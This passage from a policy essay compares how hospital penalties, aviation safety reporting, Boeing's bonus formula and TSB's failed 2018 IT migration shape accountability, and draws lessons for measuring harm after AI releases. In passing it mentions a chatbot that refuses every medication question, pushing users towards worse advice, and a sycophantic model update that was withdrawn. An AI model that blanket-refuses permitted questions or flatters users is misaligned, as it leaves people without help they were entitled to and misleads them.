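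This comparison alone can't separate the programme's effect from that of anything else that changed over those years. In *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018) therefore tested whether deaths rose faster than they had before the programme. Among heart-failure patients, the death rate within 30 days of discharge rose by 0.27 percentage points between two periods before the programme, by 0.49 points after Congress announced it, and by another 0.52 points after penalties began. The increase after penalties began was 0.25 points larger than the increase before the programme, equivalent to 250 more deaths per 100,000 patients.

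Deaths after pneumonia also accelerated, but deaths after heart attacks didn't. The increase occurred mainly among people who died without being readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were turning patients away. However, when Wadhera and colleagues counted deaths within 45 days of admission, including those in hospital, they found no significant increase for any of the three conditions. Some deaths may have happened at home instead of on the ward.

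Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018) reached a more reassuring conclusion using month-by-month data in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After Hospitalization*. They found that heart-failure deaths after discharge had been rising since 2007, with no statistically significant change when the programme was announced or when penalties began. But their estimates are compatible with some harm. The monthly rise went from 0.004 to 0.010 percentage points after the announcement, which would add up to an extra 0.18 points over 30 months. Wadhera and colleagues estimated 0.22 points for about the same period, so the two teams disagree mainly about whether the change could be due to chance.

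MedPAC argues that heart-failure patients in hospital had become sicker because doctors were treating milder cases elsewhere. Heart-failure admissions per person fell by 9.1% between 2010 and 2017, and more of the patients went on to hospices. Death rates fell after adjusting for how sick patients were. But this adjustment relies on the same diagnosis records that made readmissions look better than they were, and MedPAC accepts that part of the improvement reflects coding. MedPAC also found that hospitals with larger falls in readmissions had slightly larger falls in deaths, which is evidence against widespread harm.

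Deaths were already rising before 2010, which is the best reason to doubt that the programme was the main cause, but the years since haven't been encouraging. *Trends in Mortality After Incident Hospitalization for Heart Failure Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Vohra, Moghtaderi and colleagues, 2024) followed 1.26 million patients admitted between 2008 and 2018 and found that deaths in hospital fell substantially while deaths after discharge hardly changed. In 2019 MedPAC recommended replacing the programme with one that counts both readmissions and deaths. In the version it modelled, a hospital would gain as much by preventing deaths as by preventing readmissions.

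### Penalties for having poorer or sicker patients

Poor patients return to the hospital more often, partly for reasons it can't control, such as bad housing or nobody to help at home. Until 2018 CMS compared every hospital with the national average, but it then began comparing hospitals within groups of similar ones. McCarthy, Vaduganathan and colleagues (2019) calculated the effect of this change in *Association of the New Peer Group–Stratified Method With the Reclassification of Penalty Status*. Among the fifth of hospitals with the most poor patients, the share with a penalty fell from 92% to 78%, while among the rest it fell only from 76% to 74%. By fiscal 2026 hospitals with the most poor patients had an average penalty of 0.33%, slightly below that of hospitals with the fewest, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

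Grouping hospitals by their share of low-income patients can excuse poor care as well as account for poverty. MedPAC cites government research in which hospitals with more low-income patients had worse results even after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. A lower standard may protect these hospitals from unfair penalties but leave their patients with worse care.

It also doesn't account for illness missing from the records. More than half of people on Medicare now belong to private plans called Medicare Advantage, which tend to attract healthier people. The programme has judged hospitals on the patients who remain in traditional Medicare. *Hospital Readmission Reduction Program Penalties for Hospitals With High Medicare Advantage Penetration* (Chopra, Ryan and Hoffman, 2026) estimated that where private plans are popular, the remaining patients are sicker in ways CMS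 can't see. Correcting for this at 3,203 hospitals would shift $284 million to $297 million in annual penalties, more than half of the total, from some hospitals to others.

That estimate assumes that the popularity of private plans reflects hidden illness and not differences in the quality of care. The researchers controlled for several features of hospitals and counties, but they couldn't observe hidden illness directly. CMS is adding private-plan patients to the calculation, according to HealthLeaders, and this should remove some of the distortion. If Chopra and colleagues are even roughly right, a risk adjustment that CMS had refined for years still misdirected a large part of the money.

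### Surgeons who could choose their patients

Hospitals have limited freedom to refuse an emergency, but surgeons can decline a risky operation. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues compared elderly heart patients in those states with patients elsewhere, before and after publication. Bypass operations became more common, but the increase was among healthier patients. Sicker patients had worse outcomes and their treatment cost more. The researchers concluded that, at least in the short run, publishing the death rates did more harm than good.

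Earlier studies were much more positive. *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (Hannan, Kilburn and colleagues, 1994) reported that the adjusted death rate fell from 4.17% to 2.45% between 1989 and 1992. *The Effects of New York's Bypass Surgery Provider Profiling* (Peterson, DeLong and colleagues, 1998) found that deaths among elderly bypass patients fell by 33% in New York between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally. It also found no sign that New Yorkers increasingly had to leave the state for surgery.

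These results can all be true, because deaths among surgical patients will fall if surgeons improve and also if they stop operating on the patients most likely to die. Dranove and colleagues included heart-attack patients whether or not they had surgery, so their data could show harm to patients whom surgeons had turned down.

### Nursing units that reported more errors

A count of recorded mistakes can mislead even when no one falsifies it. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) studied drug errors in eight nursing units at two hospitals. Units whose nurses rated their manager and teamwork more highly had more recorded errors, though Edmondson had expected the better-led teams to have fewer. A second researcher, who didn't know the error rates, visited the units and judged how openly people discussed mistakes. The more open units generally had more recorded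 errors.

Edmondson thought nurses in the open units reported more errors because they were more willing to, not because they made more. Eight units are too few to prove this, and nobody knew the true number of errors in each. But if she is right, a bonus for low counts, like the oil companies' bonuses, could have gone to the manager who frightened the nurses most. Medicare avoids this problem with readmissions because it learns of them from the bills hospitals must send to get paid.

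### Counting harm after an AI release

An AI developer could adopt a fixed window and count every serious incident in, for example, the 90 days after a release. The deployment team would know in advance what it had to answer for, and moving to another product wouldn't end its responsibility. Outsiders with access to the data could look for suspicious changes on either side of day 90, as the heart-failure researchers did at day 30. If users took a year to become dependent on a chatbot, a 90-day window would miss it.

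Teams would also need some form of risk adjustment. A chatbot for people in crisis will have more users who harm themselves than one that edits spreadsheets, however careful its team is. If the developer does the adjusting, it can improve its score by labelling more users as high-risk. Random assignment in an A/B test is a better option, which developers have and Medicare lacks. It gives both groups about the same mix of people, including those with unrecorded illnesses, but the groups have to be very large to measure rare harms.

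To catch reclassification, a company should count neighbouring categories together. If "safety incidents" fall by 50 and "quality complaints" rise by 50, it has probably relabelled the incidents rather than improved the product. Refusals can also hide harm. A chatbot that declines every question about medication will have no recorded incidents of bad medication advice, but some of the users it turns away will get worse advice elsewhere. Applying the equivalent of Dranove and colleagues' method would mean following everyone who asked, including those who got no answer, which is difficult once they have closed the app.

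Developers could also copy how CMS introduces a measure. The agency will add readmissions after sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, to the penalties in fiscal 2030. For two years before that, hospitals will get confidential reports showing what they would have lost, according to CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026). A similar trial period would let a company find faults in a new measure of harm before bonuses depended on it.

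The hardest part of the hospital penalties to copy for AI is the data on outcomes. About one in five heart-failure patients returns to hospital within a month, and Medicare finds out because it pays for the second stay, even at a different hospital. Serious harm from a chatbot is much rarer, and nobody keeps a comparable record. If a user goes to hospital after weeks of delusional conversations with a chatbot, the hospital may never learn about them, and the developer may see only that the user has stopped logging in.

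## Aviation: protection for those who report mistakes, and Boeing's pressure to deliver

Medicare can track readmissions through hospital bills, but aviation has no equivalent record of every time two airliners pass too close or a pilot misunderstands an instruction. It therefore depends on people to report mistakes, including their own. American regulators encourage this by waiving some penalties for those who do. After a panel blew out of one of its airliners in January 2024, Boeing tried to change behaviour by giving safety much more weight in its bonus formula. It reduced that weight after a year.

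### What happens to a pilot's report

The Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of a crash. On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the way into Dulles airport in Virginia and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

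The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for the reporting system, and the space agency NASA has run it since April 1976. Few pilots would want to report their own mistakes to the FAA because it can fine them and suspend their certificates, whereas NASA has no power to do either.

Suppose a pilot climbs above an assigned altitude by mistake and reports it on NASA's form. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read the report within five working days, and one may telephone the pilot for details. They remove anything that could identify the people involved. NASA date-stamps the strip with the pilot's name and address and returns it to the pilot as proof of filing. NASA keeps no copy of the strip and later destroys the original report, but a version without names may go into a public database.

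The pilot needs the date-stamped strip if the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, for example from a controller. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the certificate if all of these conditions hold:

- the violation was "inadvertent and not deliberate";
- it didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
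- the FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the pilot sent NASA the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he or she should have noticed it.

The FAA also promises not to use the reports themselves as evidence, except for reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA passes on with the names attached. The waiver covers only the FAA's penalties, so it doesn't stop an airline from disciplining its own pilot.

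### Where an honest mistake ends

European law also restricts employers. Regulation 376/2014 (European Union, 2014) defines just culture as one that doesn't punish front-line staff or others for actions, omissions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but doesn't tolerate "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts". *Just Culture Body*, from Luxembourg's Directorate of Civil Aviation, explains that employers may not punish staff for reporting, or for appearing in a colleague's report, unless one of the exceptions applies. Staff can complain to the Just Culture Body if an employer punishes them anyway.

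Unlike Google's blameless postmortems, just culture requires somebody to decide who was negligent. Article 16 of the regulation, quoted on the web page *European Union Regulations*, removes protection for wilful misconduct and for a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" that goes with a profound failure of professional responsibility. This is a high bar, but some cases are still hard to judge. Skipping a check because the manual is confusing looks like an honest mistake. But a mechanic may also skip it because the supervisor wants the plane out and everybody on the shift does the same. That violation is deliberate, though most of the blame may belong to the supervisor.

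The European Commission reviewed the regulation after five years and found more and better reports, but also difficulties in applying just culture. *A system safety perspective of 'Gross Negligence'* (2023), a thesis at Lund University, concludes that it is unrealistic to expect all of Europe to agree on where acceptable behaviour ends. The American waiver has a similar problem. A pilot can make a turn on purpose without realising that it leads into restricted airspace, and then has to persuade the FAA that the violation was inadvertent. AOPA's *NASA’s potentially complicating caveat*, an article by lawyers for a pilots' association, is about this requirement that the violation be inadvertent.

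### What two million reports can show

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days, 8,841 a month in 2023 and now usually more than 10,000. It has issued about 8,150 alerts from over 2.3 million reports, or roughly one for every 280. NASA sends the alerts to organisations that can fix the hazard, but it can't order them to act.

Some alerts have had clear results. After one in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted X on closed pavement and move it closer to the runway, so that pilots wouldn't mistake the area for a taxiway. The airport pointed out that the markings already met official standards, which means an ordinary inspection would have passed them. NASA says the reports also contributed to larger changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation and tasks during critical stages of a flight.

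NASA calls the number of accidents that confidential reporting prevented "unknowable". Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same period, and American aviation had no comparison group without confidential reports. The best evidence is therefore the specific hazards that people fixed after a report.

As with near misses at refineries, the number of reports measures danger poorly. It fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. When it rose strongly in 2023, NASA called this a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) was more cautious about a fall in monthly reports to its own programme, from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. Its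 *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests milder weather, better compliance and lower participation as possible reasons.

The reports are also voluntary, and NASA doesn't verify them, so the system is good at revealing that a hazard exists but can't show how common it is. In February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695 of the 8,846 reports, while mechanics sent 260. The low number from mechanics doesn't show that they rarely make mistakes, because their mistakes can take longer to notice. A controller may see a pilot's altitude error within seconds, which gives the pilot a strong reason to claim the waiver, but a missing bolt can stay hidden for months, and a mechanic who doesn't know about it can't report it.

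### Schedule pressure at Boeing

A warning helps only if someone acts on it, which at an aircraft manufacturer can mean stopping the production line. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, Washington, urged the head of the 737 programme to halt production because employees were exhausted and under too much schedule pressure, but Boeing kept the line running.

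Two 737 MAX airliners crashed soon afterwards, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. The main fault was in the design, so the crashes don't prove Pierson right about the factory. But in 2020 the US House transportation committee found schedule pressure in the design work too, and concluded that competition with Airbus had led Boeing to cut costs, protect the MAX's schedule and avoid slowing the production line. Boeing also wanted airlines to be able to introduce the plane without expensive simulator training, which gave it a reason to play down MCAS.

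The accident of 5 January 2024 began in the factory. About six minutes after an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 left Portland, Oregon, it lost a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, traced the fault back to Renton. The NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) gives this sequence:

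1. On 18 September 2023 workers opened the plug to repair rivets on the fuselage. Nobody made the required record.
2. The next day somebody closed the plug without the four bolts that hold it in place. Boeing reserved this job for certain technicians, none of whom was at work at the time.
3. Because there was no record, no quality inspector checked the plug.
4. Boeing delivered the plane, and the plug moved upwards a little on each flight until it came off.

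Michigan Public (2025) reported that any one of the four bolts could have prevented the accident, and that when the board met in June 2025, investigators still didn't know who had closed the plug.

An aircraft factory completes jobs in a planned order. If a part is late or defective, managers can hold the plane until the problem is resolved, or move the plane along and have the job done later. Boeing calls the postponed jobs travelled work. Moving the plane along protects the delivery date, but a different crew may have to do the job in a place not meant for it. Late repairs may also require workers to reopen something colleagues have already finished, as they did with the door plug.

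The board gave the cause as inadequate training, guidance and oversight, without mentioning delivery targets. Direct evidence of pressure to deliver comes from a separate FAA case covering September 2023 to February 2024. The FAA found hundreds of quality violations at Renton and at Spirit AeroSystems, the fuselage supplier. It also found that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the delivery schedule, although the colleague had determined that the plane didn't comply with the standards.

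This colleague belonged to a unit of Boeing employees who carry out checks on the FAA's behalf. Unlike X's safety staff, members of the unit can refuse to approve a release, but they work for the company that wants to deliver the plane. A government inspector general had warned in 2021 that Boeing's arrangements didn't make them independent enough, according to Ars Technica's *Boeing faces $3.1M fine for door plug blowout, hundreds of safety violations*.

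More reports alone might not have prevented the door-plug accident, because Boeing and the FAA already knew that the factory had trouble recording removed parts. The NTSB called these problems "repetitive and systemic" and criticised the FAA for not making sure Boeing fixed them. Boeing also had a voluntary safety management system, which is supposed to find hazards before they cause harm, but the NTSB judged it inadequate.

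### A bonus formula that lasted one year

In 2023 Boeing based 25% of each business unit's bonus score on operational performance and the rest on financial results. After the accident it raised the operational share to 60% in Commercial Airplanes, the unit that builds airliners, and based that share only on safety and quality. The operational share stayed at 25% in the defence and services units. Boeing's *2025 Investor Update* (2025) lists measures including travelled work, rework, employee safety and "shadow factories", Boeing's term for places where workers fix planes that have already left the production line.

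Commercial Airplanes scored 0% for 2024. If Boeing simply added up the weighted parts, the unit earned nothing for safety and quality either. Defence also scored 0%, and services scored 56%. Executives who weren't assigned to one particular unit received the average of the three scores, 19%. David Calhoun, who had stepped down as chief executive in August, got no annual bonus. The top executives covered by the plan received 14% of their target on average.

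Boeing dropped the 60% formula after that year. Since 2025 a single score has set bonuses for its executives and more than 100,000 other employees. Financial results make up 80% of the score, and "safety and execution" makes up 20%. Execution includes milestones for new aircraft and defence programmes, so safety accounts for less than 20%. Boeing says one score unites the workforce around common goals, and it has kept the structure for 2026.

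The score for 2025 was 131% of target. The first two columns of figures come from Boeing's *2026 Investor Update* (2026), and the last is the points divided by the weight.

| Part of the 2025 score | Weight | Points earned | Result against its own target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free cash flow | 40% | 76 | 190% |
| Core earnings per share | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| Revenue | 20% | 40 | 200% |
| Safety and execution | 20% | 15 | 75% |
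| Total | 100% | 131 | 131% |

Employees therefore received well over their target bonus in a year when safety and execution fell short. Kelly Ortberg, the chief executive, had a target bonus of $3 million and received $3.93 million. He would have received $4.08 million if safety and execution had been on target, so the shortfall cost him $150,000, or about 0.7% of his $22 million target pay. He would still have received $3.48 million if safety and execution had scored zero.

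Safety may not have caused the shortfall. The setbacks Boeing lists for 2025 are delays in certifying new versions of the 737 and new seats. Its safety entries are all successes, including an injury rate of 1.54 against a target of 1.6. Figures of this kind misled BP's executives about the risk of explosions. The directors gave the individual goals no fixed weights and judged them as a whole, so outsiders can't calculate what safety contributed.

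There is a reasonable argument for relying on financial results. Boeing's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) names "first-time quality and safety" as a driver of all three financial measures. Slower production after the accident, together with a strike and losses on other programmes, meant that a share award granted to executives in 2023 paid nothing. But the statement also names on-time delivery as a driver of all three measures. A manager who delivers a plane with a missing bolt improves the figures at once, and any resulting loss may come years later or never.

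Boeing can also reduce an executive's bonus to zero for poor individual performance, though all six executives in the proxy statement received the standard 100% for 2025. Its clawback is broader than Microsoft's because it covers some negligent conduct that compromises product safety.

### Signs of improvement

Boeing reports that travelled work on the 737 at the end of the line has fallen by 75% since March 2024 and that defects in fuselage assembly at Spirit fell by an average of 45%. If these figures are right, workers now have less need to reopen finished sections. The proxy statement gives a 60% reduction in rework across Boeing's airplane programmes, whereas the investor update gives 30% for the 737 and 787. These two figures are harder to interpret because they may cover different programmes or periods.

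It is hard to credit the bonuses with much of this progress, because over the same period Boeing also retrained mechanics, added inspections, rewrote thousands of instructions and bought Spirit, while the FAA limited its production. Boeing also reports further progress in 2025, after it cut the weight of safety in the bonus formula.

Staff surveys could show whether employees feel freer to raise problems, but Boeing has published little more than the participation rates, which were 82% of the workforce in February 2025 and 79% in November. It says the second survey "measured progress". The NTSB thinks a safety management system needs accurate, continuing data on safety culture, so the unpublished scores would be useful to outsiders too. In June 2025 the NTSB acknowledged improvements at both Boeing and the FAA but wanted them to get better at identifying manufacturing risks, according to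 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

### The regulator's cap on production

Soon after the accident, the FAA capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 a month. It agreed to raise the cap to 42 in late 2025 and to 47 in May 2026. *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026) calls the cap unprecedented.

Boeing and the FAA agreed on six indicators that help determine whether the factory is ready to build more planes a month. They include employees' proficiency, shortages of parts, hours of rework per plane and the number of unfinished jobs when a plane leaves the factory. Boeing also uses them in its bonus scorecard, but far more money depends on their effect on production. Going from 38 to 42 planes a month would add 48 planes a year, or $2.4 billion in annual revenue if each brings in, say, $50 million.

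The FAA sought a far smaller fine of $3,139,319, the most the law allowed, for violations that included the door plug and the pressure to sign off a plane. That equals about 18 minutes of Boeing's 2025 revenue of $89.5 billion. Boeing paid in January 2026, but the public learned of the payment only when Reuters reported it, according to *Boeing Paid $3.1M FAA Safety Fine Without Public Disclosure* (Tolomia, 2026).

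Like Google's error budget, the FAA's cap ties output to quality, but an outside body enforces it, so a chief executive in a hurry can't overrule it. The FAA imposed the cap only after an accident, whereas Google's teams know in advance what will stop their releases.

A production cap removes only some of the pressure, because managers can still rush the planes they are allowed to build. It also has no effect once something else holds production below it. By autumn 2026 the supply of wings was doing so, according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*. Boeing still wants to reach 52 planes a month in 2027. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports that a new 737 assembly line must pass an FAA audit before it can deliver planes. These checks depend on the FAA supervising Boeing better than it did before the accident.

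An AI regulator could similarly restrict a new model to a small share of users until the developer's monitoring passes an outside audit. The developer would then earn more by making the monitoring work, and a fault that the tests missed would reach fewer people.

### When a bonus discourages reports

NASA's system removes a punishment so that people will report mistakes. Boeing's bonus formula uses money to change priorities, and the two approaches conflict when an honest report lowers someone's bonus.

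Suppose a Boeing mechanic finds a defect that will take 20 hours to fix. Recording it adds to the plane's rework hours, which can reduce the bonus score and delay a production increase. If the mechanic fixes it without a record, the figures look better, but no inspector checks the work. A missing record let the door plug leave the factory without bolts, and a bonus for low rework could reward the same failure to record work.

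A single mechanic has little motive to hide a defect under the company-wide score, because 20 hours make no visible difference to a figure that covers more than 100,000 people. The same dilution weakens a shared penalty. But many unionised employees can earn bonuses based on safety and quality at their own site, where a single crew's records matter more. Site managers have the strongest motive to hide defects, since they can influence many records at once.

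Boeing now audits a random sample of documented part removals, but that sample can't include a removal nobody documented. Surprise inspections of the planes have a better chance of finding a missing bolt. Boeing (2025) describes unannounced product audits at five of its airliner sites, in addition to the scheduled ones.

Boeing has also changed the stamps that mechanics and inspectors use to mark completed work, which now show the employee's name. If somebody had stamped the work on the door plug, investigators could have asked that person what happened. But if employees expect punishment, a name on every job gives them a reason to keep quiet about mistakes. NASA's solution is to have reports collected by people who can't punish anyone, and to hide reporters' identities from those who can. Boeing's internal reporting channel, Speak Up, can't offer the same separation because the company runs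 it, although Boeing says it has strengthened confidentiality.

A company can use both methods if it bases bonuses on how quickly managers fix the problems employees report, or on how few unrecorded defects a surprise inspection finds. Under either measure, reporting a problem does not reduce colleagues' bonuses, and hiding one becomes riskier.

The Boeing employee whose colleague pressed for a signature had correctly judged that the plane didn't comply, and needed protection for refusing to sign. Protection for people who admit mistakes wouldn't have helped. The colleague acted deliberately, so just culture might not protect him or her. In such a case the company has to change the delivery date, or the inspector has to work for an employer that doesn't lose money when a plane is late.

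AI developers have similar near misses. An engineer might discover after a launch that the team had run its safety tests on the wrong version of the model, though no users had been harmed so far. A bonus for recording few incidents would give the engineer a reason to keep quiet. An outside body like NASA's could accept the report, remove the names and give other developers the kind of warning that TWA's pilots never got in 1974. Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation, because there are only a handful of leading AI companies and a detailed account of a fault could easily reveal the company and perhaps the team.

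## Banking: named managers, delayed bonuses and a failed software launch

Aviation regulators protect people who admit honest mistakes, while British banking regulators rely more on holding senior people responsible for failures. They require banks to settle in advance which executive is responsible for what, and to hold back part of senior staff's bonuses in case something goes wrong. Both rules applied at TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, when it moved to a new computer system in April 2018 and locked many of them out of their accounts.

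### A name for each responsibility

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began in 2016 in response to the financial crisis. Two regulators enforce it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how they treat customers. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map of who is responsible for what. Banks must also certify every year that less senior staff who could do significant harm are fit for their jobs.

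When something goes wrong, a senior manager is liable only if the regulator finds that they failed to take reasonable steps to make that part of the business follow the rules. The regulator considers how long the manager had been in the job and how much time they had to act, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS12/26* (2026). This is close to the negligence rule that Shavell describes, so a manager who checked properly and was unlucky should go unpunished.

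### TSB chose the date first

TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds' computer system. The Spanish bank Sabadell took over TSB in 2015 and wanted to move it to a new version of Sabadell's own system by the end of 2017. Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run the system with help from 85 subcontractors.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* to TSB (2022) criticises the bank for planning "right-to-left", choosing the launch date and then fitting the work to it. TSB later acknowledged that the date, 5 November 2017, had been "deliberately ambitious" and "based on very little information", and had served to make staff and suppliers work fast. When TSB realised in September 2017 that it would miss the date, it publicly promised to launch in the first quarter of 2018, almost a month before its board approved a new plan. The new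 plan put much more emphasis on testing, but it soon fell behind too, and TSB departed from some of its own testing principles to keep to the schedule.

TSB did move some services early, including cash machines and the mobile app. These had faults, which TSB was sometimes slow to fix. It saw the faults as expected dips in service and assumed that the system would be mature by the main launch. It also ran a pilot with more than 1,600 employees, but that was equal to about 0.03% of its customers, so the pilot could reveal little about how the system would cope with all of them.

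The new system had two data centres, which were supposed to be identical and to share the work. TSB had planned to test them running together, but in the weeks before the launch it accepted a proposal from SABIS to test only one. The IT department regarded this as a purely technical matter, made the decision informally and didn't report it to the board. Testing ran so late that the final results arrived the afternoon before the board met to approve the launch. The directors also had a 972-page memo recommending that they go ahead.

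TSB switched systems over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. It transferred customers' records correctly, but its two data centres were configured differently, and online and mobile banking kept failing. Customers turned to the telephone lines and branches, which couldn't handle the demand. Some customers reported seeing other people's account details, according to the BBC's *TSB boss Paul Pester to give up £2m bonus amid IT mess*. The disruption affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not fully resolve it until December.

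The PRA thinks testing both data centres might have revealed some of these errors. The missing test was much more serious because TSB could not go back to Lloyds' system after the switch, whereas OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic update within days. IBM, which TSB called in after the failure, saw no evidence of "a rigorous set of go-live criteria", according to Finextra's *TSB testing inadequate ahead of IT migration*. TSB replied that IBM had written this after only three days' work and hadn't validated it.

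### What the technology chief failed to check

Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was the named owner of the risk that the move would disrupt the bank and harm customers. He was also responsible for supervising SABIS, whose Spanish arm he had run before joining TSB. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) to Abarca is mainly about how he handled an assurance from his former company.

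On 5 April 2018 SABIS wrote to Abarca that it felt comfortable about being ready. It cited confirmations, requested only the day before, from three of the four subcontractors it considered critical. Most of the subcontractors' confirmations mentioned tests or tasks that they hadn't finished. On 17 April Abarca told the board in a single paragraph that SABIS was prepared, adding, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board's papers didn't include SABIS's letter.

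The PRA found that Abarca had failed to:

- make sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after the trouble with the services it had moved early;
- obtain facts about which preparations were complete, since the letter partly expressed intentions and expectations;
- check whether SABIS had examined its subcontractors' assurances critically.

The regulator did not find that Abarca had been dishonest or reckless. He had been instrumental in postponing the first launch date, so he was evidently willing to delay when he saw a reason to. His breach concerned only his supervision of SABIS. His department made the decision to test one data centre, which appears in the notice to the bank but isn't among the findings against him.

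The PRA calculated Abarca's fine by taking 15% of his income of £777,356.86 in the previous tax year, which came to £116,600, and deducting 30% because he settled early. He paid £81,620, or about 38 days' income. The notice is dated 13 April 2023, almost five years after the launch.

The bank was fined much more. According to the Bank of England, TSB paid £29.75 million to the FCA and £18.9 million to the PRA, a total of £48.65 million after the same discount. TSB said the move had cost it £330 million, including compensation and fraud losses, which was about seven times the fines (City A.M., *TSB to pay former boss £800,000 this year*, 2019). Around 80,000 customers had also left. TSB therefore had a strong financial reason to get the launch right even without a regulator, as BP had at Texas City.

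### What the board didn't know

The PRA found that TSB's executives hadn't sufficiently discussed the ambitious timetable, the departures from the plan or the supplier's readiness with the board. It fined the bank for this, so Sabadell, the bank's owner, bore the cost rather than the directors who had approved the launch.

Slaughter and May, a law firm that TSB hired to investigate, was harsher, as the BBC headline *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report* suggests. The board disagreed with parts of the review. TSB (2019) replied that the directors had relied on successful rehearsals, a long period of testing, and assurances from executives and suppliers. Paul Pester, chief executive at the time of the launch, said the board would never have gone ahead if it had known that SABIS, the supplier, had taken shortcuts in testing. TSB's own IT department was partly responsible for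 those shortcuts, since it had agreed to test only one data centre.

The person who signs an assurance is easy to hold responsible. Those who receive it can say they relied on it, and the less they were told, the stronger their defence. TSB's directors could have protected themselves and their customers by asking which planned tests the bank had not carried out. Someone who answers that question falsely is in much more trouble than someone who was merely overconfident.

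### A bonus paid over several years

If a failure is discovered while part of a bonus is still deferred, the bank can reduce or cancel that part, a step bankers call malus. Clawback, which means recovering a bonus already paid, is harder to use because the employee may have spent the money or may go to court to keep it.

Until October 2025, British banks had to spread the deferred part of their highest-paid senior managers' bonuses over seven years, with the first payment in the third year. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025) cut this to four years, with payments from the first year. Banks must now defer 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of anything above that. The Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025) gives the old period as eight years, because bankers also had to hold their shares for up to a year after receiving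 them.

Suppose a senior manager earns a bonus of £1 million. Under the old rules, the bank deferred £600,000 and paid it in five instalments of £120,000. Under the new rules, it defers £264,000 of the first £660,000 and £204,000 of the rest, a total of £468,000, and can pay this in four instalments of £117,000. If a serious failure comes to light and the bank cancels everything it still owes, the manager loses:

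| When the failure comes to light | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| After 6 months | £600,000 | £468,000 |
| After 2½ years | £600,000 | £234,000 |
| After 4½ years | £360,000 | nothing |
| After 6½ years | £120,000 | nothing |

A manager who stays at the bank has more to lose, because the bank can also reduce bonuses for other years. With a bonus of £1 million every year, the unpaid total just after each award eventually reached £3 million under the old rules. Under the new rules it reaches £1.17 million, about 60% less.

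The regulators chose a four-year deferral period partly because the PRA's internal analysis showed that 70% of the bad outcomes of risk-taking had come to light within that time. But fewer than half had come to light within three years, and by then a bank can have paid three quarters of the deferred money. The regulators think other rules make up for this. For example, they expect banks to freeze all of a person's unpaid awards during an investigation. Banks can also choose a longer deferral period.

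Freezing awards mattered at TSB, where the failure was obvious within hours but regulators took more than four years to reach their findings. TSB's *Annual Report and Accounts 2018* (2019) shows that the bank paid executives no bonuses for 2018 and froze special awards connected with its integration into Sabadell until investigators had reported. Some older awards lapsed because TSB missed a financial target, so executives would have lost them whatever caused the poor results. Pester voluntarily gave up integration awards that were worth £2 million when TSB granted them. He was still due up to £1.24 million in notice pay after stepping down in September 2018, less anything he earned elsewhere from March 2019.

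The integration awards may also have encouraged haste. City A.M.'s *TSB boss Paul Pester to give up (one) bonus after IT meltdown* reports that Pester received an integration award in 2016 for leading the move to the new system, and that TSB postponed his 2017 bonus when the move was late. TSB's leaders told a parliamentary committee that financial incentives hadn't led them to rush the work. The awards created a motive to hurry, but they don't show that anyone acted on it.

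### Whether bankers take more care

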